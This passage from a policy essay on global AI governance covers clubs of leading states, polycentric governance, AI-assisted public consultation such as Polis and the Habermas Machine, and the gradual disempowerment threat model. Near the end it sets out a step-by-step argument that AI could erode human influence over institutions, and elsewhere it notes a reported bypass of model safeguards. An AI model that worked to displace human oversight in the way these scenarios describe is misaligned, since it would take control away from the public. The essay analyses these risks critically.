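Middle powers may therefore gain more by using their position to win seats in a larger club. A consortium that needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals has a good reason to give both countries votes, but Bangladesh has nothing similar to withhold. Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea together have about 4 per cent of the world's people, so giving them seats would still leave nearly everyone else unrepresented.

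### Terms that outsiders could ask for

A club of leading AI states could let any state join that accepts its rules, but new members might not get a vote. In 1959, 12 states signed the Antarctic Treaty, which declares the peaceful use of Antarctica to be in the interest of all mankind. Any UN member can join, but a newcomer gets a vote only while it carries out substantial research there. In the 1980s, Malaysia attacked the arrangement at the United Nations as a rich countries' club, while Brazil, India and China won votes by building up research programmes. If an AI club required newcomers to run a frontier project before they could vote, it would encourage more of the training it was meant to control. It could instead give votes to states that accept inspections.

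Outsiders could also ask for a share of the benefits. Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Medicines and cheap energy could improve billions of lives, but they would give the recipients no control over the project. Assurances from a project that nobody can resist are also hard to believe. Members could make them more credible by acting before the project became that powerful. For instance, they could build computing capacity on outsiders' territory or let foreign engineers check that the AI's rules forbid attacks on the engineers' countries.

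The club would give up little by granting outsiders a right to be heard. The UN Charter lets a state whose interests are specially affected join a Security Council discussion without a vote, but the Council decides which states qualify. An AI club could let any government demand a hearing before a major training run, and promise to publish the club's reasons if the run went ahead. Outsiders still could not stop the run, but they might persuade a hesitant member to vote against it.

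An expiry date gives outsiders another chance to bargain. Forethought takes the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 on interim terms and agreed to negotiate permanent ones. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The interim terms limited later members to a combined 17 per cent of the shares, which kept the American share above half.

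| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes on the governing board | 61% at first, and always more than half | No more than 40% |
| Who managed the satellites | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat's own executive, after a transition |
| Assembly with one vote per state | None | Yes, with limited powers |

The United States gave up its majority partly because other countries had gained bargaining power. Many more had joined, European governments were working on their own satellites, and the network was worth little without foreign customers and ground stations. Members of an AGI project might instead need outsiders less by the time the talks began, because the project's lead could grow every month.

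The talks also overran, and the permanent terms that members had hoped to have in force by the start of 1970 took effect three years late. The interim terms continued until then, so delay suited the country with the majority. An AI club could reverse that incentive by having its authority to train new models expire on the deadline unless members had agreed on permanent terms, though members would still control the systems they had already built.

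## Many centres of decision instead of one

In polycentric governance, many overlapping authorities make rules and none is above all the others. For AI, these authorities could include national regulators, courts, standards bodies, treaty organisations and the developers themselves. Under a club of leading states, by contrast, a few governments would make the decisions about AI.

The idea comes from a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the mid-twentieth century thought it chaotic for one metropolitan area to have many separate governments, and wanted to merge them. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that independent centres can work as a system to the extent that they take one another into account, by competing, signing contracts or cooperating, or can turn to a central mechanism to settle conflicts. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later studied the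 police in 80 metropolitan areas, as she recounted in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). They found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Areas were more efficient when many departments did direct work such as patrols, and also when only a few organisations ran the radio networks and crime laboratories.

State courts and legislatures could settle disputes among these local governments. Authorities need some such arrangement as well as awareness of one another, since two developers racing to build the same model also watch each other closely. Many authorities are therefore polycentric, rather than merely fragmented, only if they adjust to one another and share some way of settling conflicts.

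### A regime complex, but barely a system

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines a regime complex as three or more international regimes that deal with the same issue, share some members and may interfere with one another. No institution in a regime complex has authority over the rest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

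AI governance has many centres of decision. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an inventory of more than a hundred institutions. A single country can belong to several arrangements. The United Arab Emirates is one of about 50 countries in a group that promotes the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. In November 2026, it signed a declaration in Paris on protecting children from untested models, and another with the United States and eight other countries on protecting AI supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

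It is more doubtful that these arrangements form a system. They take some account of one another. The UN's scientific panel, for example, supplies evidence to its Global Dialogue. But governments also create new bodies to compete with existing ones. In July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, founded WAICO, an AI organisation based in Shanghai (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Guey and colleagues had already compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other institutions and texts, giving negative scores for an emphasis on rights and safety and positive scores for an emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, and WAICO +2.

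These scores come from founding documents, so they cannot show how WAICO will behave. WAICO might complement the older bodies by spreading access to AI while those bodies write safety rules. UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed it and said every country needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

AI governance is worse at settling conflicts. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody reported a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* One government's order cut off customers worldwide, and no international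 AI body had the authority to review it.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that only commercial AI has a regime complex, because the most strategically important systems belong to rival security blocs with incompatible aims. This overstates the division now that the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about incidents. But the claim is nearly right about frontier training, over which the two countries share no authority.

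### What many centres do well

Several centres can try different rules and compare the results. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers, while California leaves audits optional, so other legislatures may be able to see what mandatory audits add. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) predicts that such experiments will shorten the search for rules that suit local conditions. They work best when a mistake is visible and small enough to correct. Countries should not test rules on runaway AI this way, because a failed rule could lead to disaster.

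Local authorities also know things that a central one would miss. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the anthropologist James Scott, who argued that many grand state schemes failed because they disregarded practical local knowledge. A clinic in rural Kenya, for example, may discover long before an official in Geneva that a diagnostic model misreads its handwritten records.

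Having several bodies also provides backup when one fails. Suppose three independent evaluators each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The benefit shrinks if they rely on the same tests, or if the developer hides the same documents from all of them. It also shrinks if the only evaluator to find the flaw has no power to stop the model.

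Finally, with many centres, there is no single seat of power to capture, but this protects the public only if a developer needs permission from several of them. Suppose a developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of capturing each of 20 national regulators. If it needs approval from all 20, it has almost no chance of capturing enough of them. If it can train its model wherever it has captured the regulator, its chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and adding more regulators would raise that chance and make the public less safe.

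### The centralisation debate

Cihon and colleagues opened the debate over whether to centralise AI governance by looking at the history of other international institutions. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is near one end of the range, because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the environment is near the other, with hundreds of overlapping agreements.

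A central body can have more influence. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with the WTO's rules. A central body can also prevent contradictory policies. After 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to seriously harm the climate. Governments took almost 30 years to agree to phase those down too. A central body is also cheaper to take part in. A small country can perhaps afford to send an AI expert to one organisation but not to a dozen, so many forums can leave poorer states with less of a say.

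Central bodies are slow to create. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. A central body may also have to weaken its rules to attract members. The 2015 Paris climate agreement imposed few legal obligations, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. If a flagship AI organisation failed, it could discredit better proposals for years.

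With many bodies, governments can take an issue to whichever one is likely to give them the result they want, a tactic known as forum shopping. In the 1980s and 1990s, rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property away from a UN trade body where poorer countries had more influence, and eventually to the WTO. Campaigners have used the same tactic. When UN disarmament talks on landmines stalled, sympathetic governments negotiated a ban elsewhere.

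Opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Governments have discussed these weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback for a binding treaty. A new forum would let willing states go ahead without the others. But Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the more able states were to deploy such weapons, the less willing they have generally been to accept limits, so a ban negotiated elsewhere might not include the states it most needed.

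Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They proposed monitoring whether AI institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. Six years later, the institutions have done poorly at filling gaps. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, found in November 2026 that summits, treaties and declarations had appeared piecemeal, and that the declarations had no legal force.

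Chesterman doubts that institutional design is the main obstacle. States control markets and chips, a few companies decide what to build and how fast, and neither group has much reason to use its power for a common purpose. He also thinks that major changes to the world's institutions need a crisis, as the United Nations needed the Second World War. This explains well why the gaps persist, but it doesn't make design unimportant, because if a crisis does make governments willing to act, they will have little time to work out which powers to share.

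### When the weakest contributor matters most

Whether many centres are enough depends on how their contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed contributions to a public good simply add up. Cuts in carbon emissions do add up. But if each family on a low-lying island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In a search for a vaccine, the best laboratory's result can be enough for everyone.

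Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Now suppose nine of them cut their risk to 0.1 per cent and the tenth stays at 1 per cent.

| | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine at 0.1%, the tenth at 1% | 1.9% |
| Nine at zero, the tenth at 1% | 1.0% |
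| All ten at 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Nine at 0.1%, the tenth at 5% | 5.9% |

These figures are illustrative and assume the developers' risks are independent. The nine careful developers remove about four fifths of the danger, so voluntary or national action is well worth having even if it is incomplete. But more than half of the remaining 1.9 per cent comes from the tenth developer. If it made the same cut as the others, the total would fall by as much as if the other nine eliminated their risk entirely. It might instead become more reckless, for example because its rivals' caution gave it a chance to overtake them. If its risk rose to 5 per cent, that would undo about half of the others' reduction.

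The sea wall depends only on its weakest contributor, but the developers' risks depend on the other contributors too. Economists call this intermediate kind of public good "weaker-link", and Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, consider it common in international cooperation. Publishing a dangerous model is closer to the sea wall, because once one developer lets anyone download it, the others' restraint achieves very little.

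Laboratory games offer some encouraging evidence about the weakest link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people left the work to others least often when the lowest contribution decided the result, and most often when the highest did. This makes sense, because a neighbour's higher sea wall can't make up for a low one. But the players in such games gain nothing by wrecking the result for everyone, whereas an AI developer may make billions by racing, or may sincerely believe that its own risk is close to zero.

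### Which decisions need a common rule

AI policy includes decisions of all these kinds, so a single answer to the centralisation debate would be wrong for many of them.

| Decision | How contributions combine | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How schools and clinics use AI | Effects are mostly local | Each country, region or institution |
| How much to spend on safety research | Mostly total effort, though one breakthrough may help everyone | Many funders, ideally with agreed shares |
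| How to look for flaws in a model | One good test can be enough | Many evaluators, with a shared place to report |
| Whether anyone may publish a model that helps build biological weapons | The weakest contributor decides | All states able to build one, under a common rule |
| Whether to pause the largest training runs | The weakest contributor matters most | All states able to host them, under a common rule |

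The research and testing tasks in the table suit many centres, but they are also the tasks each centre is most tempted to leave to others. Governments could share the cost of expensive test facilities, much as the American police departments shared crime laboratories, while keeping their own evaluators.

A pause needs a common rule because a developer that dislikes one country's limit may be able to train in another. National rules that spread abroad can reduce this problem, but not for models that developers keep for internal use. A common rule could work without a world government or even a central agency. The United States and China could agree on the same limit, and other states could refuse to host the developers it stopped.

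*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and water to argue that networks may suit AI better than a single point of control. Ostrom showed that people can manage a shared resource without a central ruler. But irrigators can often see how much water their neighbours take, and one cheat usually does limited damage. A government may be unable to see inside a foreign data centre, and a single violation there could be catastrophic.

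### Common limits with local freedom beneath them

A common limit on training need not end polycentric governance, even though every other authority would have to obey it. One of Ostrom's early cases had a common limit on pumping groundwater. Near the Californian coast, cities and companies pumped so much that seawater began to enter the basin. They argued about it in a private association, in court and before the legislature. They eventually accepted limits that a court could enforce, and set up a public district to replenish the basin. Each user still decided what to do with its share of the water.

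*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI. Governments would coordinate on existential risks and basic rights through treaties and standards bodies, and follow different policies on the rest. This would still be polycentric if local authorities helped set the limit and held powers that the common body could not withdraw. A world agency that only let national offices choose how to carry out its orders would not be polycentric.

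Much would depend on who decided what the common limit covered. If the common body could declare any use of AI an existential risk, it could gradually take over decisions from hospitals and schools. The treaty could define the limit by something measurable, such as the computation used in training, and let a court with judges from many countries hear disputes. Governments would still need a voting rule for setting, changing and lifting the limit.

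## Using AI to combine the views of billions of people

Governments that set a common limit on AI training would need a way to learn what people want. A citizens' assembly can question a hundred people in depth, and a poll can put fixed questions to thousands, but no human staff could read what billions of people write in their own words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might be able to. AI could collect people's views, summarise them, draft statements that many people can accept, and act as a person's delegate. As AI takes over more of this work, the result depends more on whether it has understood people correctly.

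### Collecting views

Polis, an online tool older than today's chatbots, lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The software places people who vote alike near one another on a map, which it uses to divide them into groups. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares. The product, called group-aware consensus, is high only if agreement is high in every group.

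In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that the participants cast 38,252 votes and that the software found one group of 708 people and another of 386. Two invented statements show how the score would work with those groups:

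| | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 30% | 72% | 0.29 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple count of votes favours X, but Polis favours Y.

The organisers turned the highest-scoring statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses in training to judge its own answers. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written from the public's statements and one by Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics. But the organisers had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The organisers also left the model to settle conflicts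 between principles, which often involve the hardest choices.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because no principle got in unless at least 72 per cent of each group agreed with it. A minority large enough to form its own group could therefore block a principle, but a smaller one scattered within a group could not. A statement's score also depends on the number of groups, so one with 85 per cent support in every group scores 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.44 if there are five.

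The organisers also decided what participants could vote on. For instance, they removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution could not give the model that ability. The public could influence how a chatbot answered questions, but not whether Anthropic trained a more powerful one.

### Summarising views without losing minorities

A summary of a million opinions could easily leave out an unpopular one. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method with a guarantee against this. Suppose 1,000 people write about a pause in AI training, and the organisers want five statements to represent them. The method assigns 200 people to each statement. The list is fair unless 200 of the people would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statements below that level.

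The procedure builds the list one statement at a time. A language model looks for the statement that a group of 200 people would like best, as measured by how much the least satisfied member likes it. The procedure then removes those 200 people from the pool, and the model repeats the search among the rest.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 200 people would all rate some missing statement at least 7 out of 10, but rate their own statements below 7. All 200 were in the pool until the first of them left, so the model could have chosen the missing statement at that point. It must therefore have chosen one that everyone leaving then rated at least 7. But we assumed that the first of the 200 to leave rated theirs below 7.

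This guarantee assumes that the model always finds the best statement and correctly predicts everyone's ratings. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to models that make limited errors and to lists with a maximum total length. Even with perfect predictions, five statements protect only groups that make up at least a fifth of the participants. A worldwide list would need 200 statements to protect a group as small as 0.5 per cent of humanity. A government could also learn from the list what people think, but not which position to adopt.

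### Drafting a statement that people accept

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a single text that a whole group will endorse. It takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Opinions: about five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. Drafting: a language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
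3. Predicted ranking: another model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best.
4. Vote: the participants rank a few of the leading drafts themselves.
5. Critique and revision: they criticise the winner in writing, the machine produces new drafts in the same way, and they vote again.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs and uses the sizes of the majorities to choose a winner, even when majorities prefer draft A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is still limited by Arrow's theorem, in that adding or removing one draft can change which of the others wins.

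*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups of six, the researchers trained one member to write a rival statement and offered that person a bonus for winning. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest margin over amateur mediators, though the machine wrote its statements in seconds rather than minutes.

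In further groups, people's opinions moved closer together. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, but did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure itself may account for much of the effect. Those in the minority, who made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statement and 36 per cent after the critiques.

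The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, so it tested only the discussion stage.

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators, but later experiments have studied related questions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) has people reflect with an AI system before they discuss a policy in groups of three, and compares them with people who reflect unaided or watch an irrelevant video. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) adds AI agents to groups of students in China who must agree on descriptions of abstract figures.

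The evidence on the machine also comes from groups of about five people. The machine's developers warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that it might write short, bland statements for very large groups. They suggest working in layers. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of each table's common ground, then combine these statements ten at a time.

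Humanity would need ten such layers, which could bring back the problem of majorities of majorities. If a text needed six supporters out of ten at every layer, it could succeed with the support of as few as 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰) of the world's people. Seating people at random would make this practically impossible, but seating them by language or country would not.

### Sending a delegate

A personal AI delegate would take part in group discussions on someone's behalf. Developers can train one to imitate people by using examples of how they respond in discussions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard that Daniel Jarrett and others proposed in 2025, under which a delegate is good if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person the delegate represents.

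That standard works in a group of five, but in a group of billions nearly any delegate would meet it, because one person almost never changes the outcome. Errors that all delegates share are more serious. Suppose 55 per cent of people would vote for a pause, but a shared bias makes the delegates of 20 per cent of supporters vote no and those of 5 per cent of opponents vote yes. The pause then gets about 46 per cent of the vote and fails.

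Low and colleagues found signs of such sameness on Habermolt, a public website where AI delegates discuss questions for their users. Each delegate interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join discussions on its own. Delegates wrote more similar opinions when they used only their notes than when they first interviewed the user on the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

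Users can correct what a delegate has written, but only eight of 91 had done so. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably never looked. A private delegate's mistakes may go unnoticed, whereas a legislator who misrepresents voters will face journalists and rivals who point it out.

### A constitution from a billion users

AI companies have begun to consult people worldwide. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its existing rules, and OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. In a follow-up, OpenAI let participants write their own criteria for good answers and rate how much each one mattered, but did not show these criteria to anyone else. So it learned how strongly people felt about their own criteria, but not whether others shared them.

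In August 2026, Hélène Landemore, who had also proposed a global citizens' assembly, called for a much larger exercise. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, notes that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users. She wants a global constitution for AI, produced in three stages:

- Within months, chatbots would ask people worldwide what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models would turn the answers into a draft, with separate results for each region.
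- People would then discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the text.

The first stage is technically plausible. Landemore reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in a week. But it mainly asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, and did not ask them to write rules for Anthropic. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team wrote with advice from the model and some outside experts.

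Landemore compares her constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite. States that refused to take part might lose access to chips or joint safety research. A widely supported text could help a coalition impose such penalties, though its members would still have to agree on them.

### Who would be left out

A billion users are about 12 per cent of humanity. Suppose 60 per cent of them want faster AI development, but only 30 per cent of everyone else does. Worldwide support would be about 34 per cent, but a consultation of all billion users would show 60 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would almost certainly come much closer to 34. Organisers could give more weight to answers from underrepresented countries or age groups, but the consultation would still miss people who avoid chatbots because they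 distrust AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their chatbots in China, so the consultation would need Chinese developers to take part.

Landemore accepts that the users may be unrepresentative, but replies that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions out. This is a fair defence of an interim draft that people can replace, but a weaker defence of an irreversible decision, such as publishing a dangerous model.

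Language creates a less visible inequality. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Suppose a model correctly guesses which of two drafts a person prefers 90 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in Yoruba. A unanimous English-speaking group would appear to favour its draft by 90 to 10, and a unanimous Yoruba-speaking group by 60 to 40. With a lead of 20 points instead of 80, each Yoruba speaker would in effect have a quarter of an English speaker's influence. Letting people see and correct the model's predictions would help. So would a final vote by real people, but it could not bring back a draft that the predictions had already eliminated.

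### Agreement on a text and a decision under conflict

People who disagree about a pause might all endorse the sentence "AI development should be safe, and governments should be ready to slow it down". It fairly states their common ground but leaves open whether training should stop. The developers of the Habermas Machine allow for this when they suggest that some participants may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly.

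Low and colleagues found a similar tension when they compared ten ways of producing a joint statement. Two AI judges scored how practical each statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The website's own method produced the statements that delegates were most likely to recognise as their own, but one judge gave these an average of only 2.2 and the other 1.5. Statements that name a deadline or an enforcer are more useful, but they give somebody a reason to reject them.

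The participants in the British experiments had little to lose if others endorsed a text they disliked. A developer facing a real pause in development might pay people to submit opinions or flood the system with fake accounts, and governments might coach their citizens. The participants also never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. These relationships may matter most to the losing side, which has to accept the result.

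Critics also question whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim for consensus. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to relying on preferences because a ranking does not record a person's reasons. One person might oppose a pause because she expects China to cheat, and another because he is waiting for a new drug. A ranking would not show that better inspections could change her mind but not his. Edelman and colleagues want systems that record values and the reasons for them, though they admit this approach is still mostly theoretical.

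### Whoever runs the model

The operator of such a system can bias the result without falsifying anyone's opinion. When Low and colleagues told a model to be specific, one judge's average score for practicality rose from 1.8 to 3.9. A company could just as easily tell its model to stress the benefits of AI, and few participants would notice. The model may also have a slant that nobody intended. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 leading models, some of which expressed more secular or individualist values than any of the 88 countries in a large international survey. But Tessler and colleagues looked for a political slant in the Habermas Machine's statements and found no evidence that it explained how people changed their minds.

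To make tampering easier to detect, an operator could use an open model, which anyone can download and run, and publish the model's instructions before the consultation begins. Auditors could then feed the same opinions into the same system and compare the results. They would need access to what people wrote, which could endanger participants in authoritarian countries, so trusted auditors might have to work with the data in private.

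Another safeguard would be to have several rival organisations process the same opinions with different models and publish any disagreements. This would expose one operator's bias, but not a bias that all the models share. On Habermolt, delegates that users ran on systems they chose themselves wrote opinions that were as similar to one another as those of the website's own delegates.

AI auditors can also disagree. Low and colleagues asked two models whether delegates would find the more specific statement closer to their users' views than an ordinary summary. One model favoured the more specific statement in 26 per cent of the clear cases, and the other did so in 87 per cent. Asking a random sample of the participants themselves would be slower but much more convincing.

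### A say at every stage of development

Consultations about how a chatbot should behave come late in its development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people should have a say at every stage. They would help decide whether to build a system for a given purpose, what data and objectives to use, whether it is ready for release and how it behaves afterwards.

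They describe the finished system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is one person's stated preferences and Y is the answer. This lets researchers test whether public input has any effect, for example by running the system with and without one person's preferences and counting how often including them makes the answer worse for that person. Requiring the system to treat everyone alike is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone would satisfy that rule.

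They suggest deciding whether to build a system by letting people set conditions it must meet and using the median of their proposed limits. The same rule could set how large a training run must be for a pause to cover it. If five people propose limits of 10^24, 10^25, 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 operations, the median is 10^26. If the person who proposed 10^28 asked for a limit a million times higher, the median would stay the same, but the average would rise about a million times.

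Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of the list of people with preferences because it ultimately decides what f looks like. Public control in their model therefore stops short of choosing f. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its public feedback as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI. The feedback may improve OpenAI's rules, but the people who give it cannot make the company adopt a change or stop a training run.

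AI tools could make consultations much more inclusive by collecting views from more people in more languages at low cost. They could also improve decisions by finding compromises and applying a published rule to millions of opinions. Putting a result into effect would still require a law, a treaty or a binding promise from developers. The tools could support accountability by keeping a public record of how a consultation reached its result, but they give people no power to dismiss whoever ran it. A legislature could assign consultations to a public body whose head it can remove, and give every participant the right to see and correct what the system recorded in their name.

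## Whether the institutions keep their hold as AI takes over human work

Institutions for collective control work partly because powerful people depend on everyone else. Ministers need taxpayers, companies need staff and customers, and rulers need soldiers who will carry out orders. Advanced AI could weaken each kind of dependence. A country might then still hold elections and keep its courts open, but the public would find it harder to make powerful people do what it wants.

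Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence in this way without any coup, revolt or sudden jump in AI's abilities. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Governments, markets and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes, spending and cooperation.
2. AI will become able to supply most of what they need more cheaply.
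3. Competition will push companies and governments to use AI instead of people.
4. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, for instance when people with less money also have less say in politics.
6. People will eventually be unable to reverse the process.

All six steps are empirical claims. Those about what AI will be able to do, how fast competitors will adopt it and whether people could reverse the result are forecasts. History offers mixed evidence on whether institutions serve people because those institutions need them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had needed millions of them as soldiers and munitions workers. But migrants do most of the work in Qatar without political rights, and pensioners do little paid work but have great influence in democracies because they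 vote. Being needed seems to help people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate, and secure rights can protect people who aren't needed.

### What oil states suggest

Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest existing comparison. Their income comes from owning a resource (rents), so they need little tax from their citizens' work. In rich democracies, income taxes and social security contributions, mostly on wages, supply about half of government revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that oil states have little incentive to look after their people, and that governments funded by taxes on AI would be in the same position. The paper is wrong, however, that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim it also makes about Venezuela.

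Kuwait is a better example of what citizens might lose. The government employs most working Kuwaitis. In May 2024, the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their salaries but lost their main means of controlling the state.

Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and still is. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800, and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oilfields from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it brings down established democracies. This is somewhat reassuring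 for voters in Europe and America, but oil states still need people to guard palaces and run ministries. If AI could do those jobs too, the danger would be greater than it has been in oil states.

### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that everyone would lose out. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, he points out that people who lost their wages could still own shares and land. AI could invest for them, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned.

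Davidson accepts that wealth would become much more concentrated. The poorer half of American households own under 3 per cent of household wealth, so if wages disappeared and income followed ownership, they would get about 3 per cent of all income. They would depend on the state for the rest, and could not go back to work if the payments stopped. David Duvenaud, who wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that such people might feel forced to become full-time activists, because campaigning would be their only way to get a higher income.

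Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require AI that doesn't pursue what people want or end with a few people in charge. He finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives with truthful AI advisers would all lose control, and guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Formal authority may protect leaders less than he expects. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time. Collective control has also failed if a few officials and owners keep their power while everyone else loses theirs.

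*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They may well keep these legal rights, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether using them will still change what governments do.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička gives a better reason for hope in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026). He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but leave out feedback that slows it. People form movements, demand laws and reject products, sometimes because of what they expect AI to do. He calls a social upheaval caused by such expectations a "social singularity". American voters' opposition to data centres supports his view that people will resist. But strikes and boycotts work by withholding labour and money, so resistance is likely to be more effective before AI has replaced most workers.

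### Judging what one oversees

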